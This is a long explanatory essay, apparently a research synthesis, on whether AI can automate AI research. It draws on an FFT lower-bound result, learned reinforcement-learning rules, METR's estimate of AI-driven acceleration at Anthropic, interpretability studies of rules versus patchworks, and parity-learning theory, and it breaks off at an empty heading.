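Patel's example for the fourth step is the transformer itself. Before it was published in 2017, many researchers had identified attention, its central operation, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. But if the parts were all there, many capable people failed to combine them for two years, and the right combination is much easier to see in hindsight. A tireless machine would have found it sooner only if each attempt took little enough compute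 to test and the good one was easy to recognize.

### A better Fourier transform

One of the results behind Patel's first step concerns computational structure directly. The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound, and works out how strongly each of n frequencies is present. For four samples a, b, c and d, the outputs are

- a + b + c + d
- a − ib − c + id
- a − b + c − d
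- a + ib − c − id

where i is the square root of −1. Each output takes three additions or subtractions if you compute it separately, for a total of 12. But the first and third outputs both use a + c and b + d, and the other two both use a − c and b − d. If you compute those four quantities first, each output takes only one more step, and the total falls to 8.

The shared sums are a small example of reusable structure, since each serves two outputs. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, applies the same trick repeatedly and needs about n log₂ n steps. For decades nobody knew whether the factor of log n was necessary.

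On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published the answer for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that each gate in such a circuit multiplies two earlier values by any constants and adds the results, and that a circuit's size is its number of gates. OpenAI proved that every circuit for the transform needs at least a constant times n√(log n) gates, and that, for any positive ε, a constant times n(log n)^(1/2 + ε) gates is enough. The table compares the formulas at n = 2²⁰, or about a million samples, where log₂ n is 20.

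| Method | Formula | Gates, with any unknown constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each output separately | about n² | 1.1 trillion |
| FFT | n log₂ n | 21 million |
| New result, ignoring ε | n√(log₂ n) | 4.7 million |

The new circuit starts with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform, written as a product of many operations that each multiply by +1 or −1. By handling many inputs together, the circuit can replace this product with a polynomial that gives exactly the right answer in almost every position, and whose degree grows only like the square root of the number of operations. The positions where the polynomial fails are predictable, so the circuit can correct them.

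Coin tosses illustrate where the square root comes from. The product of 20 signs depends only on how many are −1. If the signs are random, that number is between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time, and a polynomial of degree 8 can match the product at those nine values. With 2,000 signs, 100 times as many, the likely range is only about 10 times as wide.

In the table, the new circuit uses about 4.5 times fewer gates than the FFT, but that assumes a constant of 1. If the circuit actually needs C × n√(log₂ n) gates, it beats the FFT only when log₂ n is greater than C². That takes more than about 34 million samples if C is 5, and more than 2^10,000 samples, a number with over 3,000 digits, if C is 100. The preprint doesn't give the constant. Gate counts also leave out the time a computer spends moving data around, which accounts for most of the running time of real FFT programs, so Maier expects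 scanners and audio software to keep the old method.

Most of the algorithms AI has recently discovered seem to have the same limitation. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) calls them "galactic", meaning that their constants are too large for them to be useful at any practical input size. Cook (2026) similarly wrote in *Faster Fourier Transform* that an earlier version of the Fourier result, from October, beat the FFT only in a "VERY theoretical sense".

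The work is still hard to dismiss as evidence of discovery. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the October result alongside a way to multiply whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, both from the same unreleased model. Harvey (2026) reports in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that mathematicians widely believed n log n was the best possible. The model therefore did more than prove something everyone expected. It did have human work to build on, including a 2023 result by Josh Alman and Kevin Rao that reduced the constant for the Walsh–Hadamard transform. This fits Patel's picture of persistent work with existing ideas.

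### Machine search for learning rules

A Fourier transform doesn't learn anything, so it can't show that machines are able to discover a better way to learn. The strongest evidence for that comes from reinforcement learning. In hand-designed methods such as DQN, a person decides what the agent should predict, usually its future reward, and how it should update those predictions. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiscoRL in *Nature*, a system that learns these choices. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes how it works:

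1. An agent plays a game and makes predictions, which start out with no fixed meaning.
2. A second network, the teacher, reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent's next update.
3. Gradient descent moves the agent's outputs towards those targets.
4. After several updates, the system works backwards through them to find out how a small change in the teacher would have affected the agent's reward.
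5. Gradient descent then changes the teacher in the direction that raises the reward.

Researchers then freeze the teacher and use it to train new agents from scratch. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* reports that the agents' predictions came to identify events such as large upcoming rewards, although nobody had programmed the system to look for them.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues trained an earlier learning rule only in toy environments and found that it did reasonably well on Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57, a rule learned from 57 Atari games, did better on those games than any earlier hand-designed rule and also worked on unfamiliar games such as NetHack. Disco103, learned from a wider range of games, was stronger still. More variety and more computation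 improved the search for learning rules, much as they improve pretraining.

The search also took a lot of computation. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form, and Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialized processor cores. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tried a much smaller search, with 225 million steps in 16 randomly generated games. The resulting rule beat an untrained teacher on all 26 games tested, but DQN did better on most of them, including all six designed by people. Even Disco103 beat DQN on only two of those six when the agents were small and training was short. A rule that does well in the conditions where it was discovered may not do well elsewhere. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the related question of whether Disco103 still works when a teammate is learning at the same time.

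DiscoRL also keeps gradient descent for training both the agent and the teacher. The teacher is a specialized network, so its success doesn't show that a general-purpose model can do the same work.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, is closer to the automated researcher in Patel's argument. Like FunSearch, it improves programs by testing changes that language models propose. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* used it to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. For each action, these algorithms keep a running total of regret, which is how much better the player would have done by choosing that action. AlphaEvolve's version, VAD-CFR, discounts regret according to how volatile it is, and it outperformed the leading hand-designed methods.

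Here a general-purpose model helped find a better learning algorithm, and the algorithm is readable code. But the researchers could score each candidate by having it play a game, and large-scale pretraining is much more expensive to test.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies already use models heavily in that more expensive kind of research. Patel cites an OpenAI post showing that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most increased their spending on them from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 in the summer of 2026. Spending measures use rather than progress, so evidence from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is more informative.

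METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that a small team spent with the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the design. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks.

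| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range with other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. On the main estimate, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7, and on the lowest figure in the table it would have made almost no difference. The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

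The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the initial rise in late 2025. AI assistance apparently contributed little to one large jump, which came with the model Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that, after interviews with the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

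Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful here because they might show whether AI is helping to find better training methods or mostly speeding up work on existing ones.

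METR says publicly that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggest it might soon. So far, the assessment is evidence that people are doing research faster with AI's help.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be getting far more than a twofold boost. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods, which multiply the value of each unit of compute. Suppose each normally contributes half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

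Finding methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

To triple the rate without more experiments, labour would have to increase ninefold. Cotra starts with a range of 4 to 9 times to allow for some uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

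The formula also shows why many automated researchers might achieve less than one would expect. A hundred times as much labour, with the same experiments, would improve methods only 10 times as fast. This assumes that labour and experiments have equal weight. AI might also choose better experiments, but running them would still take resources.

### Checking a proof and judging a training method

The comparison with mathematics is weakest in the resources that experiments require. OpenAI wrote its Fourier proof in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Maier reports that the blogger Ikesan reran the check on an Apple computer in about four hours. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the theorem from 1/2 to 1/3, the check correctly rejected the altered theorem. A model working on proofs can therefore make thousands of attempts and quickly learn which ones are right.

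No such checker exists for a learning algorithm. A developer can test a new pretraining method on a small model within hours, but the gain may disappear in a larger one, and a method whose benefit grows with compute may look worse in every small test. Confirming that a method works at scale may require a run that uses a substantial share of the company's computing power. No company can do thousands of such runs, even if its researchers cost very little.

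In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. If they are right about the chasm, it matters which side AI research falls on. Making a training program run faster is clearly verifiable, but deciding which weakness of today's learners matters most, and how to measure it, is much more open-ended.

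Cindy Wu made a similar objection to Patel on X. She wrote that before a system can improve its score on a metric, someone has to define one that captures the right thing and is hard to game, and that defining it is most of the work of building general intelligence. Patel replies that AI research already has good metrics. He calls loss on unseen text the basis of progress rather than a mere proxy, because it is what pretraining aims to reduce. He also suggests measures that don't depend on any one method, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity.

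Patel has a good answer for pretraining in its current form. Loss is a precise number, and cheating is hard if the test text is new to the model. But loss doesn't measure the gains from post-training, and Mowshowitz points out that developers' scores are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Optimizing for loss could also steer the search away from the learner that Patel says is missing, because people learn from little data without being especially good at predicting the next word.

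Such a learner would do well on the video-game test, which takes fairly little compute. Passing the relativity test would be a more convincing sign of original thought, but every attempt would need a newly trained model. Nearly all attempts would probably fail, and failures that look alike would provide little information to guide a search.

Wu also objected that Patel underestimates how much of AI progress comes from data. Patel responds with a study he funded, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and better ways to generate synthetic text, and AI researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields. Patel concludes that models could take over this work as well.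 That seems plausible, but it would mostly improve the training data for gradient descent. Models could automate a large part of AI research this way without finding a replacement for the learning algorithm.

Other researchers expect human judgement to remain a bottleneck for longer. In a September discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not arrive by 2036. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said that progress might keep getting stuck wherever models have poor judgement or can't check their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

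Patel's reply to critics fits this surprisingly well. He agrees that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and his argument relies on them being very good at one narrow kind of work whose results spread to other kinds of work.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said the answer depends on how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. The human brain suggests that data efficiency could improve a lot. But an automated researcher that keeps only what scores better would reach a better learner only if each step scored higher than the last. Early neural networks often did worse than hand-written rules, but people kept working on them because they believed in the idea.

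## Do large networks learn reusable rules or many special cases?

The four positions first disagree about what networks trained with today's recipe already contain, which partly determines how far that recipe is from the best possible learner. Zach Furman's program-synthesis hypothesis, like Branwen's account of scaling, implies that a large network replaces stored cases with general procedures as it trains on more data. Critics such as Chollet suspect that much of what looks like a procedure is a patchwork of approximations, each reliable only near the examples that produced it. Test scores alone can't distinguish the two, because a large enough patchwork also gives the right answers, so researchers have to examine the networks' internal workings.

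### What would count as finding a rule

Anyone with a copy of a network can record all its weights and activations (an activation is the number a unit puts out for a given input). The hard part is working out what billions of such numbers mean. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, and they rely on a few basic tools:

- A probe is a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that researchers fit to read some quantity off the activations. If it works, the information is present, though the network may make no use of it.
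- In an ablation, they switch off one part and check what gets worse.
- In a substitution, they replace a part with the formula they think it computes. If the network works as before, the formula was probably right.
- In a weight sweep, they change one weight gradually and watch the output.

A lookup table contains only questions and answers, while a rule usually also needs intermediate quantities, such as the running total in a long sum. To show that a network follows a rule, researchers therefore have to name those quantities, find them in the activations and show that the answers depend on them. They also have to show that one mechanism handles all the cases, because a network with separate procedures for adding apples and adding dollars would pass the earlier checks for each procedure even though it had learned a collection of special cases.

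### Addition as rotation

The small network that learned addition modulo 113 passes all of these checks. Imagine a clock face with 113 marks. Turn the hand by 55 marks and then by 71, and it stops at 13, because passing the top takes care of the wrap-around. Nanda and colleagues found that the network does this with sines and cosines, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It also uses several clocks at once. On clock k, each mark is worth k/113 of a full turn, or an angle of w = 2πk/113. For inputs a and b, the steps are:

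1. The first layer turns each number into a point on the circle: cos(wa) and sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine the two rotations with the school trigonometric identities, cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1 for the right answer, where the leftover angle is a whole number of turns, and less than 1 for all the others.
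4. The output layer adds up these scores over all the clocks, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network the team studied most closely used five clocks, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One clock would be enough in principle, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. For 55 + 71, clock 14 assigns a score of 1 to the right answer, 13, and 0.998 to a wrong answer, 21. If the scores from all five clocks are added with equal weight, 13 gets 5 and 21 gets 1.4.

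Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those units with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output severely hurt performance. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%. So the network depends on these frequencies, and the rest of what it computes slightly hurts its performance.

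The team used the same analysis to explain the late jump in test accuracy, called grokking. They tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training questions with those frequencies removed.

| Passes through the data | Inside the network | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training answers | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The rotation procedure forms and takes over | Still low |
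| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers fade | Jumps to nearly 100% |

So the network had learned the rule well before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) says that "noise" from the memorized solution had been hampering the general one. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, because the rotation procedure does the same job with smaller weights. The test score alone did not show the steady progress made over about 8,000 passes.

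This is a toy case with a single task and a rule that every answer followed, but it still took a lot of manual work to find out how the network's solution worked. Grokking also depends on the training set-up. It takes far longer with weaker weight decay, and with enough training data, training and test loss fall together with no delay.

The rule is also narrower than the one a person would learn. The network has inputs for only 113 numbers, and all its angles are multiples of 1/113 of a turn, so it would need retraining for a loop of 127. It found computational structure that works for 12,769 questions, but not a general "add, then wrap around" step that works for a loop of any size.

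### Structure that sharpens with training

A network that learns one rule suddenly doesn't explain why loss falls so smoothly with scale. One possibility is that larger networks store steadily more special cases. Another is that their internal structure improves at a predictable rate, and Farrugia-Roberts (2026) looked for evidence of this in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*.

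The networks in this study had to predict sequences of ten letters, each an A, B or C. The sequences came from a hidden Markov model, a machine with three internal states that emits a letter each time it moves. A network sees only the letters, so the best it can do is keep a belief about the state, say 70% for the first, 20% for the second and 10% for the third, and update it after every letter. Since the three numbers add up to 100%, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs that this machine's sequences can produce form a fractal pattern in the triangle.

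Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 small transformers, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps, and tested at regular intervals how well a linear probe could recover the correct belief from the last layer's activations. The probe's error and the excess loss (the loss above that of a perfect predictor) fell together, each roughly as a power law in the number of training steps. The plotted fractal became steadily sharper during training.

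In one much longer run of 100 million steps, the probe's error stopped falling, rose a little and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a solution close to the ideal one but not identical to it. For example, if the correct belief is 0.70 and the network's value rises from 0.50 towards 0.72, the error falls to zero at 0.70 and then rises towards 0.02. Farrugia-Roberts used this explanation to predict the levelling off before it happened, although a simple version of it doesn't match the measured curve.

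The result is only a correlation, as Farrugia-Roberts says. Part of it may also follow automatically from accurate prediction. The ideal next-letter probabilities are a weighted average over the belief, so any network that predicts the letters well will contain much of the information that the probe is used to find. Accuracy on new sequences can't rule out a lookup table here either, because there are only 59,049 possible ten-letter sequences and each network trained on 640 million samples. The study varied the length of training, and with it the amount of data, but kept the size of the network fixed. It makes the idea of a scaling law for structure more concrete, but nobody has yet tested that law on larger networks.

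### Two skulls

The best-known argument on the other side comes from *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw a picture of a skull equally well. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, which makes the network's internals unusually easy to inspect.

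The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then made altered copies of the underlying networks, which started small and gradually grew. This process produced a skull, although nobody had set out to make one. For the second network, the researchers rearranged the first into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the finished picture.

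In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the left and right halves don't match until the output layer, and the hidden units show irregular patches that don't resemble a skull. Sweeping one weight in the evolved network through a range of values can open the mouth or make an eye wink, and the result usually remains a recognizable skull. In the trained network, changing any one weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

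Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network represents one idea several times in separate pieces, and "entangled" means things that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce this, even in large models. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives a more formal reading, in which two networks can behave the same in everything we observe but differ once somebody intervenes on their parts.

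Kumar and colleagues also challenge the idea that compression is enough. They point out that the shortest description of a picture of a skull need not include a separate control for the jaw, because the jaw never moves in the picture. Compression alone doesn't reward a learner for preparing for changes it hasn't seen, but a person who wants to draw a new face needs controls for those changes.

The researchers addressed several obvious objections. They chose the printed sweeps to show both methods at their best, but they also published all the others. Two more Picbreeder images and a more standard type of unit gave similar results. They also found no hidden order when they looked at combinations of units instead of single ones.

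The comparison is still uneven because human taste guided Picbreeder. People like symmetry, and in the skull's ancestry it appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before a face did. Gradient descent had only one finished picture as its target, and nothing rewarded a reusable plan for faces. A 2011 experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. When the same evolutionary method had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image without human guidance, its networks were also bloated.

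A large model trains on billions of varied examples, which might force it to replace special cases with shared rules. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, then four, eight or trillions, but they leave this obvious experiment to future work. They also doubt that variety would be enough at the frontier of knowledge, where examples are few. Pretraining also mixes subjects that people learn in order, so a model trained on calculus before it can do arithmetic may develop separate arithmetic shortcuts for calculus.

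A November follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), tries to fix the problem while still using gradient descent. It adds a regularisation term that favours unified, factored representations. The term is off for the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and then gradually increases. The networks learned more regular representations of Picbreeder images, and the method also measurably helped in grokking experiments. This suggests that ordinary training tends to produce fracture and that a modest change could correct it, at least in small networks.

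### Signs of patchwork in language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is weaker than their evidence from the skulls. They asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They infer that the model used different procedures for stationery and animals. But a single adding procedure would also have failed if it had received a wrong number, so we can't tell from the wrong answer where the fault was. GPT-4 got both questions right. That could mean that the separate procedures had merged into one, or only that the model had learned another special case that covered birds, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.

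Studies that looked inside models are harder to dismiss. One group trained a transformer on a huge number of synthetic games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of discs, and found that it kept track of the board. Later analysis, which Kumar and colleagues cite, found that it did so with many local shortcuts. One applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. The real rule is the same everywhere on the board, and the network had plenty of examples, so in this case varied data didn't lead it to learn one general rule.

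Arithmetic in language models looks similar. Researchers have found collections of heuristics that each work within a certain range. Claude, for example, added 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum, roughly "around 40 plus around 50 is around 92". Because a rough sum serves many different pairs of numbers, the method is better described as a set of overlapping partial rules, something between a stored list of answers and a general rule.

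Kumar and colleagues also expected fracture to do the most harm at the frontier of knowledge, where models would handle new material clumsily. That prediction has held up poorly, because OpenAI's models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these models compensate for untidy internals by reasoning in many small steps and discarding most of their attempts. That may be right, but it would also mean that untidy internals are much less of an obstacle than the skull suggests.

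### How many jobs one neuron has

Since October 2026, a separate debate has led to better measurements of large models. It concerns neurons, as interpretability researchers call the hidden units in certain layers. For years, most of these researchers thought neurons were too mixed to interpret individually. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the first network's activity into cleaner features.

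In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its own examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that both have. Cammarata thinks most neurons that look mixed start by detecting one thing and then branch out to related things. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

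Cammarata's preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, but warns that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one considers a single thing.

Cammarata also trained an image model at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. The small versions had a single neuron for cars in general, while the large ones had many neurons for specific cars. So at least in vision, the larger models made finer distinctions, which isn't the same as learning more general rules.

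Three technical studies bear on parts of this picture:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found, months before Cammarata's essay, that neurons describe a model's computations as economically as sparse autoencoders do.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, in a comparison with random text. Some neurons did have several unrelated jobs. Cammarata is a co-author of this study, which Goodfire published as a companion to the essay.
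- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

Some researchers remain sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings.

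inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, raised a more specific problem. The study behind this forum post covered 23 open models and asked how many neurons each needs per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
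| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

If growth mainly replaced many special cases with a few general rules, one might expect these numbers to fall. But the test gets stricter as models improve, since 2.9% of a smaller loss is a smaller allowance, and a larger model may apply more rules to each token. The table is therefore some evidence against this simple account, but doesn't refute it.

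All this work provides more evidence about entanglement than about fracture. A neuron with one clear function is evidence that the network keeps separate things apart, but 50 other neurons could have the same function, each active in its own context. For example, a model could have some neurons that only add apples and others that only add dollars.

Some findings give direct evidence of reusable parts in models of practical size. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that supplies the name "John" for two unrelated topics: John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the writer of the fourth Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that finetuning, a later round of training on narrower data, reuses neuron functions from pretraining. However, a neuron that supplies a name is far from a general procedure, and Part 1 found that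 making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Researchers don't seem close to explaining a large model as completely as they have explained networks that do modular addition. Anthropic's interpretability team long had fully decomposing models as its main goal, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has moved substantially towards work with nearer-term safety uses, such as finding out why models misbehave.

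### Whether different models end up alike

Furman's hypothesis suggests that separately trained networks should keep finding the same few good solutions. Modular addition is a good test of this. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks learn one abstract algorithm, but its review of earlier work lists large differences in detail. Small transformers use only a few frequencies, while simpler networks use about half as many as there are numbers, or 56 for addition modulo 113. Changing the training settings can also produce different circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the features arise through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting values decide which parts of a network dominate.

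Balestriero and LeCun compared a large language model with a large vision model and found that they shared, on average, fewer than two of ten nearest neighbours. The two models overlap, but they are far from having a single shared representation of the world. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a theorem about models that give the same probabilities to every output. Under certain conditions, if one of these models represents a concept as a direction in its activations, they all do. The conditions matter a great deal, since the two skull networks had the same outputs but differed in almost every layer.

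Even strong convergence wouldn't prove that models learn rules, since networks trained in the same way on similar data could learn the same special cases.

The skull and the rotation network show that gradient descent in toy networks can find either an exact rule or a patchwork, depending on the data, the regularisation and perhaps the order of learning. There is evidence that large models contain many clean, reusable parts but do arithmetic with overlapping partial rules. No one has shown that making either kind of network larger turns a patchwork into a rule. Testing this would require choosing one skill and counting the separate mechanisms behind it in models of increasing size.

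## What theory says gradient descent can and cannot find

A network that learns a patchwork may be too small to represent the general rule, or it may be large enough but gradient descent never finds the rule. Adding parameters fixes the first problem, but the second can remain even for very simple rules.

*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2024) defines a small programming language and proves that, for every program in it, some network with a fairly short description carries it out. If a short program produced the data without errors, the network with the shortest description that fits the examples will very probably do well on new inputs. One of the paper's programs tests whether a number is prime. For numbers up to a million, some 14,000 labelled examples bring the error down to about one in 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Always answering "not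 prime" would be wrong about 8% of the time, so such a network must encode something about primes. But the theorem, like Solomonoff's, describes an ideal choice among solutions and gives no practical way to find the shortest network.

### A rule that ten units can represent

Theorists use a problem called parity to study how gradient descent searches. Each input is a string of n random bits, and the bits at k hidden positions determine its label. The label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets of positions.

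The rule is easy to represent. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a hidden layer of k units is enough, which here means ten. Identifying the rule also takes little data. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after 64 examples the chance that any wrong set still fits is about one in a million.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, finds the right set without trying them all. Take a version with three positions, and let s₁ be 1 if position 1 is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. Three examples give three equations:

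- The input 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ is odd.
- The input 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ is odd.
- The input 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

Adding the first and third equations cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ odd, so position 3 is relevant. The second equation then rules out position 2, and the first shows that position 1 is relevant. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes that the number of steps grows like m × d² for m equations in d unknowns. Solving 100 equations in 100 unknowns therefore takes roughly a million steps. Elimination needs slightly more than 100 examples because it doesn't use the fact that only ten positions matter.

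### Why averages carry almost no signal

Gradient descent has to find the same positions from averages. It helps to write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that the label is simply the product of the relevant bits. In a small network, the slope for a weight on position i is then, apart from scale,

the average over examples of xᵢ × g(x) × label

where xᵢ is the bit at that position and g(x) depends on the current state of the unit.

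Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs. If you multiply their labels together, the shared positions cancel and leave the parity of the positions where the rules differ, which is odd as often as it is even. A guess with nine of the ten positions correct therefore scores 50%, the same as a guess with none correct, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close.

This limits every slope. For any function of the input whose average square is 1, the squared correlations with all the possible parity rules add up to at most 1. With 1.7 × 10¹³ rules, the average squared correlation is at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which corresponds to a correlation of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Detecting an average that small against random variation takes on the order of 1.7 × 10¹³ examples, as many as there are sets to try.

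The general result is the statistical-query bound. A statistical-query learner can query the average of a quantity over the data but not individual examples, and each answer may be off by a small tolerance. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, any such learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance to learn arbitrary parities. For a fixed number k of relevant positions, Barak and colleagues give a minimum number of queries that grows like nᵏ. The bound doesn't apply to elimination, which combines individual examples and so uses information that averaging destroys.

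Learning can still be hard when the loss landscape is well-behaved. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies networks arranged as a tree of small multiplications, which can represent the parity of all n bits. It proves that no bad local minimum of a certain kind blocks the way to the solution. But from one half-learned state, every downhill path starts out almost flat, and this initial slope gets flatter as n grows.

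### What happens in practice

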